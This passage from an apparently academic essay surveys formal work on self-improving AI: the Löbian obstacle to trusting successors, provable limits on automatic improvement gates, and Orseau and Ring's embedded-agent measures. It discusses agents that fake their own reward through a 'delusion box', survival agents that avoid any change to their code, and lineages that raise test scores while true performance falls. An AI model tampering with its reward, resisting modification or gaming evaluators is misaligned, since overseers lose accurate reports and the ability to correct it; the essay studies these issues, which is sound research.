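The simplest example is a machine that knows its own code and prints a copy, which has exactly the same level as the original. Alexander replies to this objection that the machine cannot know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself. A result by W. N. Reinhardt rules this out for an idealised truthful machine that knows its own code. The reply preserves the theorem, but it also shows that a machine can produce a truthful child without knowing that the child is truthful.

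A small change to the copy makes the child better than the parent. Suppose the parent is in fact truthful and adds two statements to the copy's knowledge: the parent's code and the claim that everything the parent knows is true. Both statements are true, so the child is truthful too. The child now totally endorses the parent, so by Alexander's theorem it has the higher level. The child can do the same for a grandchild, and so on without end. In each generation, the parent gives its child a true statement that the parent cannot know to be true.

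This construction removes the supposed barrier to an explosion, and a machine has no obvious need to prove more about its products than human engineers do. But it doesn't show that an explosion will happen. Each step may be only the mechanical move from ω to ω + 1, which Alexander would not count as creative. And if the first machine believed one falsehood, every descendant could inherit it.

Learning from the outside world weakens the barrier further. Alexander considers a child that gathers observations after its creation, and suggests telling the parent what the child has observed before comparing the two. The parent then stays ahead if it still knows that the child is truthful, but it is now better informed than when it wrote the child's code, and the child may already have surpassed that earlier version.

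### Trusting a successor whose moves nobody can predict

A designer that does insist on vouching for its successor faces a practical difficulty before it reaches any theorem. If it could predict everything the successor would do, it could do the same things itself, and the successor would not be much of an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* uses its title as the name for reliable reasoning about future versions that may be far more intelligent than the reasoner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, announced the report in *New report* (2015).

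LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Vingean reflection* uses Deep Blue as the standard example. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. This justified an abstract belief that it would try to win and would do so effectively. Similarly, in formal work, the designer reasons about all of the successor's actions at once ("whatever move the successor makes, it will first have proved that the move is safe") rather than about particular ones ("the successor will move its queen").

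Logic poses a problem here. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a faster successor that uses the same axioms and rule. The argument for building it is that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe, so whatever it does will be safe. The last step assumes that what T proves is true. To justify it, the machine must prove, from T, statements of the form "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".

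Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb formulated in 1955, limits when a system can prove such statements. If any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. A machine that could prove the required statement for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones. If it trusted T about all statements, it could also prove "0 = 1".

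*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) with identifying this "Löbian obstacle" to certifying successors. The obstacle applies even to trivial changes, such as deleting a line of code that never runs. The new version would use the same axioms as the old one, so the machine could not justify trusting it by this argument.

The machine can trust a successor with weaker axioms. If it uses T together with the statement "everything T proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses T alone. That successor can approve only one with still weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the one before. This closely resembles Alexander's result, in which a parent that knows its child's code, and knows that the child is truthful, always outranks the child.

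Dropping the demand for a justification leads to a different failure. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares describe the procrastination paradox in a model where the agent's future versions are part of its environment. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can wait. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's. Because each version trusts the next, none of them ever presses the button. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a choice between agents whose trust in their own reasoning makes them inconsistent and agents whose trust has no basis, which tend to be consistent but wrong.

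One of several partial solutions replaces certainty with probability, so that a system can hold approximately accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without proving itself correct. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* takes a related approach, replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It argues that the formal obstacles limit recursive self-improvement but don't rule it out, and that current systems lack a good internal model of how they process inputs, make mistakes and respond to changes in themselves.

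*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Löb's theorem follows when sentences can refer to themselves and an agent meets three conditions: it believes whatever its logic proves, it believes the consequences of its beliefs, and when it believes something, it believes that it does. The paper shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and computer science, which satisfy these conditions, become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves. It presents two alternatives that avoid the problem and still give a defensible account of human-like belief. An agent needs a consistent logic to trust a successor in this way, but someone still has to use that logic to show that a particular successor is safe.

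*Embedded Agency* also notes that the results up to 2019 applied only to limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which look for an option that is good enough. A machine looking for the best possible successor has to prove more, because it must compare each design with all the others.

Designers can also require proof of something weaker than an increase in intelligence. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that systems which inspect and modify themselves should accept only modifications that carry proofs, so that people can establish properties of the whole system. Proving that new code will never delete a user's files is much easier than proving that it will make the machine more intelligent.

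### Testing a successor instead

Most AI developers rely on tests, not proofs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check, or gate, can approve every improvement and reject everything else if it must decide on every proposed successor in a finite time.

In the example, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program scores 0, and consider a successor that runs the gate on its own code. If the gate approves the successor, it outputs 0, so the gate has approved a program that is no improvement. If the gate rejects the successor, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Making the gate random does not help, even if it may err a third of the time, because an ordinary program could work through all the possible coin flips and calculate which verdict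 is more likely. Requiring the gate only to find one improvement in a list of proposals does not help either, because whoever writes the list can include a successor of this kind and fill the rest with copies of the current program.

The proof extends to any score that depends only on the function a program computes, provided some program scores higher than another. Υ meets both conditions, so no automatic check can approve exactly those successors with a higher Υ than their creators.

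The self-improvement premise can still hold despite this result, because it does not need a perfect gate. A gate that approves only some improvements could still let successive agents improve, and the theorem doesn't establish how many improvements such a gate would miss. Most successors also don't run the gate on themselves to defeat it. Moser and colleagues regard their construction as a formal version of a familiar problem, in which the process that proposes updates learns to satisfy the evaluator without achieving what the evaluator is supposed to check.

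The guarantees hold again if the gate runs each candidate for a fixed time and considers a fixed number of candidates. It can then find an improvement whenever one of the candidates is better, but only better on the limited test. Moser and colleagues prove that a lineage's score on such a test can rise in every generation while its true score falls. Suppose a machine faces 1,000 tasks, of which the gate tests 100. The machine solves 50 of the tested tasks and 500 of the others. Each successor solves one more tested task and ten fewer of the others. After twenty generations, the gate has approved every change and the test score has risen from 50 to 70, but the total number of tasks solved has fallen from 550 to 370.

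## Put the agent's program inside the environment

In the workshop, an engineer could edit any member of the lineage except the first, because the original designer's program was still outside the environment. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who devised the bounded self-rewriting agent, removed this exception in a series of papers from 2011 and 2012. They put the agent's code in the environment, then its memory, and finally the computer that runs it. Orseau and Ring present the result as the first formal measure of intelligence for fully embedded agents.

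### Code that the environment can change

Ring and Orseau's first paper of 2011 let the environment read the agent's code but not change it. Their *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) also lets the environment change the code. The agent proposes the code to run next, and the environment returns the code that will actually run, which may be the proposed code, a damaged copy or something entirely different. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the returned code.

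One example is a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. It can be very cautious about exploring. Suppose that pressing the left button deletes its code for one step, after which the environment restores it, and that the right button is harmless. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never presses left again. If the left button later became harmless and opened a useful door, the agent would not find out.

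A survival agent also has no reason to improve itself, since a better program differs from the original just as a broken one does. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent designed to seek reward can end up behaving in the same way. Their argument uses a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent replace its observations, including the reward signal. A reward-seeking agent will set the box to show the maximum reward of 1. If it would otherwise earn 0.5 per step, it will do this at the latest when it assigns a probability of two-thirds to the box existing. From then on, the main threat to its reward is a change to its code. In the case they analyse, the only possible replacement is a simpleton program that sets the box to 0, so the agent keeps the maximum reward if and only if it keeps its original code.

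The argument doesn't apply to replacements that would leave the box at 1, so a reward-seeking agent might still accept some rewrites. But it is a good reason not to measure embedded agents by observed reward, because an agent with such a box gets the maximum score whatever else it can do. Ring and Orseau compare four designs and find that only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, since it learns little from observations it has made up.

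### Memory that the environment can change

In Legg and Hutter's framework, a policy chooses actions based on the true history. A real machine has only a record of that history, and other parts of the world may be able to alter the record. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring isolate this problem by letting the environment change the agent's memory but not its code.

An agent can detect some forgeries. If the record shows it pressing left in a situation where its code always makes it press right, the record is false. But an environment can avoid such mistakes by, for example, letting the agent act for ten steps, deleting the last five from memory, changing the last remaining observation and repeating the process. After 1,000 steps, the agent remembers about 500, and every action it remembers is consistent with its code. A reliable clock would reveal the missing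 steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could still deceive a reward-seeking agent any number of times by switching between complete false histories of the right length.

Letting the environment alter the agent's memory also changes which agents do best. Take an environment with two buttons that records which one the agent presses at the second step. From then on, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing the other button and 0 for pressing the same one. Whenever it presses the same button, the environment resets the agent's memory to what it was at the second step. A deterministic program responds to the same memory in the same way, so it presses the same button forever and gets no reward. A program that chooses at random gets an average reward of 0.5 per step. With an accurate memory, a deterministic agent could have noticed the lack of reward and tried the other button.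 AIXI, which has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, is deterministic, so it would do worse here than the random program.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers a partly protected machine more realistic. A small memory that the environment can neither read nor change would store keys for checking whether anyone had altered the rest of the machine. This is sensible engineering, but it partly brings back the dualistic framing, because it assumes that nothing in the world can read or change that memory.

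### The environment chooses the next program

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) turns these ideas into a measure in two moves. It starts from the bounded agent of the same paper, which outputs an action and its own next policy. The first move is to make that next policy only a proposal. Write π′ for the program that the agent proposes and πₜ₊₁ for the one it gets. After history h, the value of the current program is

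V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, π′ | o) Σ ρ(o′, πₜ₊₁ | h, a, π′) [γₜ u(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)].

The symbols mean the same as for the bounded agent, except that the second sum now runs over pairs of a new observation, o′, and a new program. It weights each pair by its probability under ρ, the model of the environment. This formula leaves out the time and memory limits for now.

This formula includes the engineer whom the earlier models left out. Suppose a machine proposes to keep its current program. The environment accepts the proposal with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 an engineer installs something better. If the current program is worth 0.5 from the next step onward and the engineer's is worth 0.8, the proposal is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. It would be worth 0.5 in a model where the machine always gets the program it names. Orseau and Ring point out that an agent of the new kind can,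 in principle, predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code.

Separate channels for actions and observations are now unnecessary, because the environment can write observations into the agent's memory and read actions from it. Only a series of proposed programs and actual ones remains.

An environment that can read an agent's code can reward different programs differently. Orseau and Ring use this to prove that no reward-seeking agent does as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent a reward of 1. Nothing the agent learns can change this, so every other agent outperforms it there.

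Two programs that behave identically, like those for the lamp in the first section, can therefore get different scores, because an embedded environment could give one of them a reward of 1 per step and the other 0. This is realistic, since an intruder may know how to break into only one of them.

The theorem does not rule out a highest average score, and AIXI is best under Υ only in that average sense. If simpler environments had more weight, as they do in Υ, an environment that punished one complicated program would have very little weight, because its description would have to identify that program. For a program with no description shorter than 1,000 bits, the weight would be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

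### The environment runs the program

The infinitely fast computer is still outside. Orseau and Ring's second move is to let the environment do the agent's computing. In the formula above, πₜ supplied the probabilities of the agent's outputs. The environment now supplies them, because it runs the program stored in it and thereby determines what the program proposes. Both sums then contain probabilities from the environment, so a single sum can replace them:

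V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Although this is shorter than the previous formula, its symbols cover more:

- πₜ is everything in the agent's part of the environment at step t, including its code and its working memory. The sum runs over all possible values of πₜ.
- π₁…πₜ is the sequence of these contents from the start to step t, which takes the place of the history.
- ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) is the probability that the environment produces πₜ after the earlier contents.
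- u is the utility of the sequence so far, a number from 0 to 1.
- γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights of all steps add up to 1.
- V is the expected weighted utility from that step onward.

An agent's score is V(π₁), the value of its first program. The best agent is the highest-value first program of at most l bits. Orseau and Ring need this limit because, when nothing is known about the environment, the best first program might be infinitely long. They interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. The limit doesn't apply to later programs, which can grow as large as the environment allows. Hibbard observes that a finite environment would make the limit unnecessary.

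The formula also has no separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent can do. As in the measures with a clock, extra speed raises the score when it lets the agent meet a deadline, but here the deadlines come from the model of the world. The agent can also improve the device that runs it, for example by adding memory. None of the measures in the previous two sections could credit an agent scored on fixed hardware for such an improvement.

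The agent also doesn't have to prove that it can trust its own reasoning, because someone outside evaluates every possible first program and compares the results. The Löbian obstacle can still affect a machine that requires proofs, but the definition of its score doesn't depend on proofs.

### A heart to protect

Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once according to fixed rules. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a pattern of on and off cells in a square. If l is 10,000 bits, the square could measure 100 by 100 cells. The surrounding cells can start in any state.

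A critical pattern in the square is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter the square and destroy the heart. The best initial arrangement is the one whose heart survives for the most steps on average. It might have to detect gliders and learn where they come from, but it does not need to contain a description of its heart or of the utility function. Unlike the survival agent, it can rewrite everything except the heart without losing utility.

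Suppose only the first three steps after the start count, with a weight of 1/3 each. One program never rewrites itself, and its heart survives each step with probability 0.8. Another uses the first step to rewrite itself. It is more vulnerable during the rewrite, so its heart survives that step with probability 0.7, but with the new program the heart survives each later step with probability 0.95. The table shows the probability that the heart is still intact after each step. The score is the average of the three probabilities.

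| Program | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rewrites itself | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.512 | **0.651** |
| Rewrites itself in step 1 | 0.7 | 0.665 | 0.632 | **0.666** |

The rewriting is only just worthwhile. If only two steps counted, the fixed program would score higher, 0.720 to 0.683. Over ten steps, the rewriter would score higher, 0.562 to 0.357.

Working backwards also shows where the gain comes from. If the heart survives the first step, the old program's value over the remaining two steps is 0.8 × (1/3 + 0.8/3) = 0.48, and the new program's is 0.95 × (1/3 + 0.95/3) = 0.618. The measure therefore gives the earlier and later programs separate values from the same point, as the comparison question requires. The rewriter's final lead is so small because these values count only if the heart survives the first step.

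A machine that does no rewriting can get the same score. Suppose a third program waits, survives the first step with probability 0.7, and then receives the better program from an engineer. It also scores 0.666. The sequence of programs may be the same in both cases, so it may be impossible to tell from the record who made the change. Checking whether the old program's output caused it requires looking at the model of the environment. Orseau and Ring's measure can describe a program changing from either source, but whatever happens to the first program later counts toward its score. They remark that only the processes that define the first program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice, and that the programmers are also part of the environment.

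The measure also doesn't answer the link question. Suppose a fourth program only maintains a thick wall around its heart, and survives each step with probability 0.95. It scores 0.903, far more than the rewriter, but never designs anything. Orseau and Ring mention the protective skull as one reason intelligent agents last in our universe, but a thicker skull would not make an agent a better engineer.

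### What the assessor has to supply

Υ comes with a set of environments, a rule for weighting them and a reward signal. Orseau and Ring's formula has none of these, so whoever applies it has to supply the utility function and the model of the world. A different choice of either can reverse a ranking.

In the example, raising the fixed program's chance of surviving a step from 0.8 to 0.82 raises its score to 0.681, above the rewriter's. Two assessors who agree about what the programs do in ordinary conditions could therefore disagree about which is more intelligent because they expect slightly different numbers of gliders. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we have very little insight into ρ, which represents the universe we live in. For the bounded agent, they suggest starting from a mixture of all environments, as AIXI does, and biasing it with whatever knowledge seems relevant. That would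 be reasonable here too, but the assessor would have to choose which knowledge to use.

The utility function matters just as much, especially for successors. Suppose the fixed program spends its first step making a copy of itself elsewhere on the grid. The original still survives each step with probability 0.8, and from the second step onward the copy independently has the same chance. If only the original heart counts, the score remains 0.651. If utility is 1 as long as either heart survives, the probabilities for the three steps are 0.8, 0.768 and 0.696, and the score is 0.755. The formula doesn't favour either utility function. If utility were always 1, every program would score 1, including an empty one.

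The copy also shows that it is hard to say what the agent is. The first program has a clear boundary, the square that the programmers filled. After one step, its cells and their neighbours have affected each other. The heart may later drift out of the square altogether. Orseau and Ring say that from then on πₜ is best seen as a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function examines, and that the window may cover the entire environment. They list "Who is the agent?" and "What is an agent?" among the questions their framework makes it possible to discuss, but do not answer them.

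The formula scores only the first program, π₁, and has no general way to pick out and score the second or tenth program in a self-improving lineage. In the heart example, we knew which program was new because we stipulated it. One could extract a later program and enter it as a first program in the original conditions, where the rewriter's improved version would score 0.903. But this works only if someone can say which cells belong to the program, those cells fit within the length limit, and the program doesn't rely on things its predecessor built nearby.

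The framework's generality is therefore its main attraction and its main weakness. It can represent any way of placing an agent in a world and any later change to the agent. Wyeth and Hutter accept in 2025 that it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. This criticism seems right if one expects the formula to rank machines by itself. A defender could reply that AI developers always have some purpose and some beliefs about the world, and that the formula correctly describes what they should want from the program they are about to run. Orseau and Ring do say that it represents the goal of people trying to build general AI. But a precise description of what a developer wants does not give two developers a scale for comparing their machines.

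### An agent that predicts its own value

Hibbard calls the framework elegant but makes a more practical objection, that it provides no way to calculate ρ. AIXI can at least compare its models of the environment with what it has observed. Orseau and Ring's formula has no comparable procedure because it makes no assumption about how the agent observes anything. Hibbard concludes that the framework cannot be the basis of a solution for agents that change and are part of their environment.

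His alternative starts from a problem with planning. A machine with limited computing power cannot work out in detail what it would do with more, because doing so would require the power it doesn't yet have. It could simulate its improved self slowly, but the world would keep changing in the meantime. Methods that plan by imagining possible futures step by step therefore struggle to evaluate an upgrade, and they struggle with damage for the same reason.

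Hibbard's self-modelling agent instead calculates how much utility followed each of its past actions, with later utility discounted. It then searches for the model that best explains these values, balancing fit against simplicity. It uses the model to predict the value of each possible next action and chooses the action with the highest predicted value. Suppose adding memory has usually led to a value of about 0.6, and carrying on unchanged in similar conditions has led to about 0.4. The agent will add memory again without knowing what thoughts the extra memory will make possible. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* combines this approach with a way to keep agents from corrupting the source of their rewards.

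He gives chess as evidence that such predictions are feasible. In 2013, Ferreira found an approximate relationship between a chess program's search depth and its rating, so one can estimate the strength of a deeper-searching version before building it. This supports predictions about adding more of the same resource, but it is less helpful for predicting the effects of a kind of rewrite the agent has never tried. A lineage would need that kind of rewrite if its old methods of improvement stopped working. Hibbard proposes a training stage in which developers damage the agent and force it to try various upgrades, so that it has some experience to learn from.

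Unlike Orseau and Ring, Hibbard specifies how to compute every quantity in his formulas, though no machine that people could build would be able to calculate them exactly. But the result is a design for an agent, not a measure of intelligence, because the predicted values depend on the agent's own utility function, experience and model. If one machine predicts 0.6 for its next upgrade and another predicts 0.8, this doesn't imply that the second is or will become more intelligent.

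Hibbard's simulations also suggest that the value of an upgrade depends on what rivals have. In them, two programs repeatedly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each program tries to learn the other's behaviour using a table that grows when the program wins and shrinks when it loses. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the contest stable. The simulations give some support to Hutter's idea that a small advantage could become decisive, but the game is very simple and its rules give the winner more computing resources.

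### Kosoy's constraints on the model of the world

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy also aims to score a program that is part of the world, but she tries to supply the missing ρ. Her *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a LessWrong forum post from 2013 or earlier, finds Orseau and Ring's framework too general without constraints on ρ. It proposes a compromise between knowing how the world works and knowing nothing about it. The assessor starts with a tentative model, such as a description of the computer that will run the program. The world follows this model for a certain learning time. After that, the assessor considers every way the world might continue and gives more weight to simpler ones.

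It would be useless for the assessor to trust the tentative model completely, because the score would omit any way of changing the machine that the model left out. Having no model would also be useless, since nobody would know what the computer would do with a program and there would be no basis for writing one.

Even with a suitable ρ, it is not obvious how to score a program that is part of the world. One method is to average the utility over all possible worlds in which the machine contains program Q. But Q may be more common in worlds that are better for other reasons. Suppose half of all robots are sturdy and survive with probability 0.9, and the other half are flimsy and survive with probability 0.5. Programs Q and R have no effect on survival, but 80% of sturdy robots contain Q and 20% contain R, while for flimsy robots the proportions are reversed. This method then gives Q a score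 of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 and R a score of 0.58.

The other method is to imagine that an outside intervention places Q in the machine, whatever came before. Both programs then score 0.7, as they should. However, this method gives poor results if someone has predicted which program the machine will contain and acted on that prediction. The imagined intervention changes the program but not the prediction, so the method leaves out the benefit of being a program that others can predict will cooperate. The two methods correspond to evidential and causal decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice.

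Kosoy's *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014) offers a more refined version. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, an alternative intended to handle cases in which others predict the agent's choices. The post first replaces the fixed learning time with a gradual one. Each hypothesis H about the world gets a weight of

2^(−L(H)) × (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, t(H) is how long it remains compatible with the tentative model, and t is how long the assessor expects that model to hold. Take a 10-bit hypothesis that contradicts the model after 10 steps and a 12-bit one that agrees with it for 1,000. If t is 100, the weights are about 0.00009 and 0.00024, so the longer hypothesis counts for 2.6 times as much. If t is 1, both agree with the model for long enough, and the shorter hypothesis counts for four times as much.

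The score of a program Q₀ is then the expected utility supposing that the machine contains Q₀, averaged over the hypotheses with these weights. This is awkward because a complete hypothesis may already imply that the machine contains something else. Kosoy therefore limits the reasoning. Every mathematical statement starts with a probability of 1/2, and the reasoner rules out combinations that lead to a contradiction within a certain proof length. It uses the greatest length at which it cannot yet exclude Q₀. In simple cases, proving what would follow from Q₀ takes far fewer steps than proving that the machine contains a different program, so the reasoner can work out the consequences of Q₀ before finding that the supposition is false.

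Kosoy interprets the score as the value of a decision about what to program into a robot, so it can be used to choose between a program and its proposed replacement before installing either. If the tentative model includes the machine's ability to reprogram itself, the score also reflects how the machine uses that ability. But like Orseau and Ring's measure, it evaluates the program in place at a chosen moment and includes the effects of all later changes in that value. It doesn't separately measure how intelligent each later version is.

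In the 2014 version, the assessor can reduce their influence by leaving the utility function unspecified and having the machine read it from a storage device. The score then covers many possible goals, which is closer to the general ability that Legg and Hutter wanted to measure. The assessor still chooses the tentative model, the timescale t and the way of locating the program in the world. The highest-scoring program also has no simple description comparable to AIXI, since every calculation takes time and has side effects. In the discussion below the post, Kosoy agrees that the problem of self-trust returns as well. An agent may be unable to use the full power of its formal system, because the system cannot prove its own soundness.

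Kosoy has since developed a different approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which addresses naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Filan (2022) discusses the approach with her at length in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Wyeth and Hutter consider infra-Bayesian physicalism a more extreme departure from AIXI's framework than the ones they examine.

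## Let the test respond to the agent's program, or drop the split

Orseau and Ring's measure can describe any change to an embedded program, but the assessor has to supply a model of the whole world. A smaller revision to Legg and Hutter's measure keeps the weighted list of environments and lets each environment's behavior depend on what the agent would do in situations it is not in. A larger revision drops the idea that a program has an intelligence of its own, apart from its hardware and surroundings.

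### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines an extended environment as one that receives the agent as an input, as well as the history. The environment can simulate the agent to determine what it would do after some other history, and base the reward on the result. In symbols, μ(history) becomes μ(π, history).

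They compare this to a game whose rules depend on what is in a box that players are free to open. Players who look inside have an advantage. In an extended environment the rules depend on the player, so they argue that doing well across many such environments requires self-reflection, which means choosing actions partly by considering what one would do in hypothetical situations.

In their "Tempting Button" environment, the agent sees a button on 25% of steps. Pushing it earns 1 and leaving it alone earns −1. On the other 75%, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment simulates what the agent would have done with a button present, and gives −1 if it would have pushed and 1 if it would not. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per step, and one that never pushes averages 0.5. Every push brings an immediate reward and doesn't reduce later rewards, yet the best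 policy is never to push.

Extended environments can also represent Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player not to take a smaller prize from an open one. If the predictor simulates the player, the best policy is to take only the closed box. Kosoy's method of imagining an outside intervention left out benefits that come from being predicted.

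Their measure, Υ_ext, uses the same formula as Υ but sums over all computable extended environments whose total reward stays between −1 and 1. Tempting Button would need discounting to qualify.

Υ_ext distinguishes some agents that Υ cannot. Suppose one agent always presses left, and another presses left unless it has already pressed right. Neither ever presses right in an ordinary environment, so they earn the same reward in every one. An extended environment can simulate a history in which the agent has pressed right and give a reward of 1 if the agent would press left next, so the first agent earns 1 and the second earns 0.

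The measure still does not depend on how a program computes its policy, because its definition requires each environment to respond in the same way to all programs with the same policy. The rewriter and the learner from the earlier example respond alike to every history, possible or impossible, so they have the same Υ_ext. Rewriting code to make it faster does not change the score either.

One example from Alexander and colleagues does not fit this requirement well. The environment rewards an agent for acting as it would with half its learning rate, the number that controls how strongly new experience changes its estimates. To do so, the environment has to find that number in the agent's code. Suppose one program stores a rate of 0.1, while another stores 0.2 and subtracts 0.1 before using it. They behave identically, but halving the stored number gives the first a rate of 0.05 and the second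 a rate of 0, so the environment may treat them differently. If the definition allowed such environments, Υ_ext would score programs instead of policies, and the rewriter and the learner could get different scores.

Even then, an environment could only read the agent's code and run edited copies of it. This does not alter the real agent, so the environment still could not represent an engineer who installs better code at step 1,001. Extended environments therefore help much less with the change question than environments that rewrite the agent.

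### Experiments with learning agents

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in Tempting Button for 100,000 steps, using five random seeds for each. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will bring, DQN does the same with a neural network, and A2C and PPO adjust a policy directly. The table's last column gives the share of buttons that an agent with a fixed habit would have to push to get the same average.

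| Agent | Average reward per step | Equivalent rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Never pushes | 0.5 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 50% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
| Always pushes | −0.5 | 100% |

All four did worse than tossing a coin. They were small learning algorithms, so the results don't show how the language-model agents of 2026 would do.

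I also doubt that success here requires self-reflection. An agent could push every button for 1,000 steps, push none for the next 1,000, and compare the averages. It would find that not pushing is better without ever considering what it would do in another situation.

A second experiment tested a modification called the "reality check". The modified agent checks whether it would have taken each action recorded in its history. If it finds one it wouldn't have taken, it freezes, repeating its first action from then on. Otherwise it acts as before. A real history always passes the check, so the agent never freezes in reality and its Υ stays the same.

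The reality check helps in an environment that rewards an agent for acting as if all its past rewards had been 0. The environment simulates the agent with those rewards set to 0. Sooner or later, this false history contains an action that the agent would not have taken, so the simulated copy freezes. From then on, the environment rewards the agent's first action and punishes all others, which is easy to learn. Alexander and colleagues combined this environment with a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 attempts each, with ten random seeds. The reality check significantly improved both, and it also helped both in a version based on the learning-rate environment.

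They regard the check as self-reflective because the agent has to work out what it would have done. But the modified agent gains by making its hypothetical behaviour trivial, which would not help it design a successor. Knowing how its code would behave in unfamiliar situations could well help a machine about to change that code, and extended environments might be a good way to test for such knowledge. These experiments did not test whether such knowledge leads to better designs.

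### A broader measure and the Church–Turing thesis

Legg and Hutter wrote that a well-defined measure broader than theirs would seem to contradict the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any procedure that can be followed mechanically. They reasoned that Υ already includes every computable environment with suitably limited rewards, so a broader measure would have to test agents on something no program could compute and still give a result.

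Υ_ext is a counterexample to the remark but not to the thesis. Every environment it includes is computable, because one program can simulate another. Legg and Hutter were right that their list includes every computable environment of the ordinary kind, but they overlooked tests that take the agent's program as an input.

A defender might point out that once we fix the agent, an extended environment becomes an ordinary one, since its responses then depend only on the history. But a test has to give every agent the same environment. The two left-pressing agents earn the same reward in every ordinary environment, so no ordinary environment can give one of them 1 and the other 0.

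The extra breadth limits which agents can be scored. Υ can score anything that sends actions and receives rewards, including a person at a keyboard or the uncomputable AIXI. Υ_ext covers only computable agents, since the environment needs a program to simulate. Simulation can also take a lot of computation. For example, an environment that rewards agents for acting as they would if history ran backwards has to retrain a copy of the agent from scratch at every step.

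### Rankings that depend on the reference machine

Whether the reality check raises Υ_ext depends on the reference machine, because someone could choose a machine that gives most weight to environments that punish freezing. Υ has the same problem. Legg and Hutter point out that switching between reasonable machines changes the complexity of any string by at most a small constant, but a difference of three bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of eight.

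That is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose environment A gives a reward of 1 for pressing left and environment B gives a reward of 1 for pressing right. Describing A takes 10 bits on one machine and 13 on another, while describing B takes 13 bits on the first and 10 on the second. Two programs get the same reward in every other environment.

| Program | Contribution to Υ, machine 1 | Contribution to Υ, machine 2 |
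|---|---|---|
| Presses left | **0.00098** | 0.00012 |
| Presses right | 0.00012 | **0.00098** |

Leike and Hutter prove that the effect can be much larger. They take an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and choose a machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. Every policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. If AIXI, defined with a different machine, chooses the bad action, it scores below 0.001. They also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

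Prediction doesn't have this problem, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so evidence gradually corrects its initial weights. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use this to construct a "dogmatic prior", a set of weights that favours an environment where any departure from a chosen policy brings a reward of 0 forever. As long as AIXI follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this. In one version, AIXI values a departure at no more than 0.0099, so it sticks to a policy worth 0.02 even if another button would earn 1. In another case, it predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, while random guessing would get half of them right.

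The paper's most damaging result for the self-improvement premise is that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. If a successor has a higher Υ than its creator on one reference machine, the creator must still do better in some environments, and a reference machine that gives those environments enough weight will give the creator the higher Υ.

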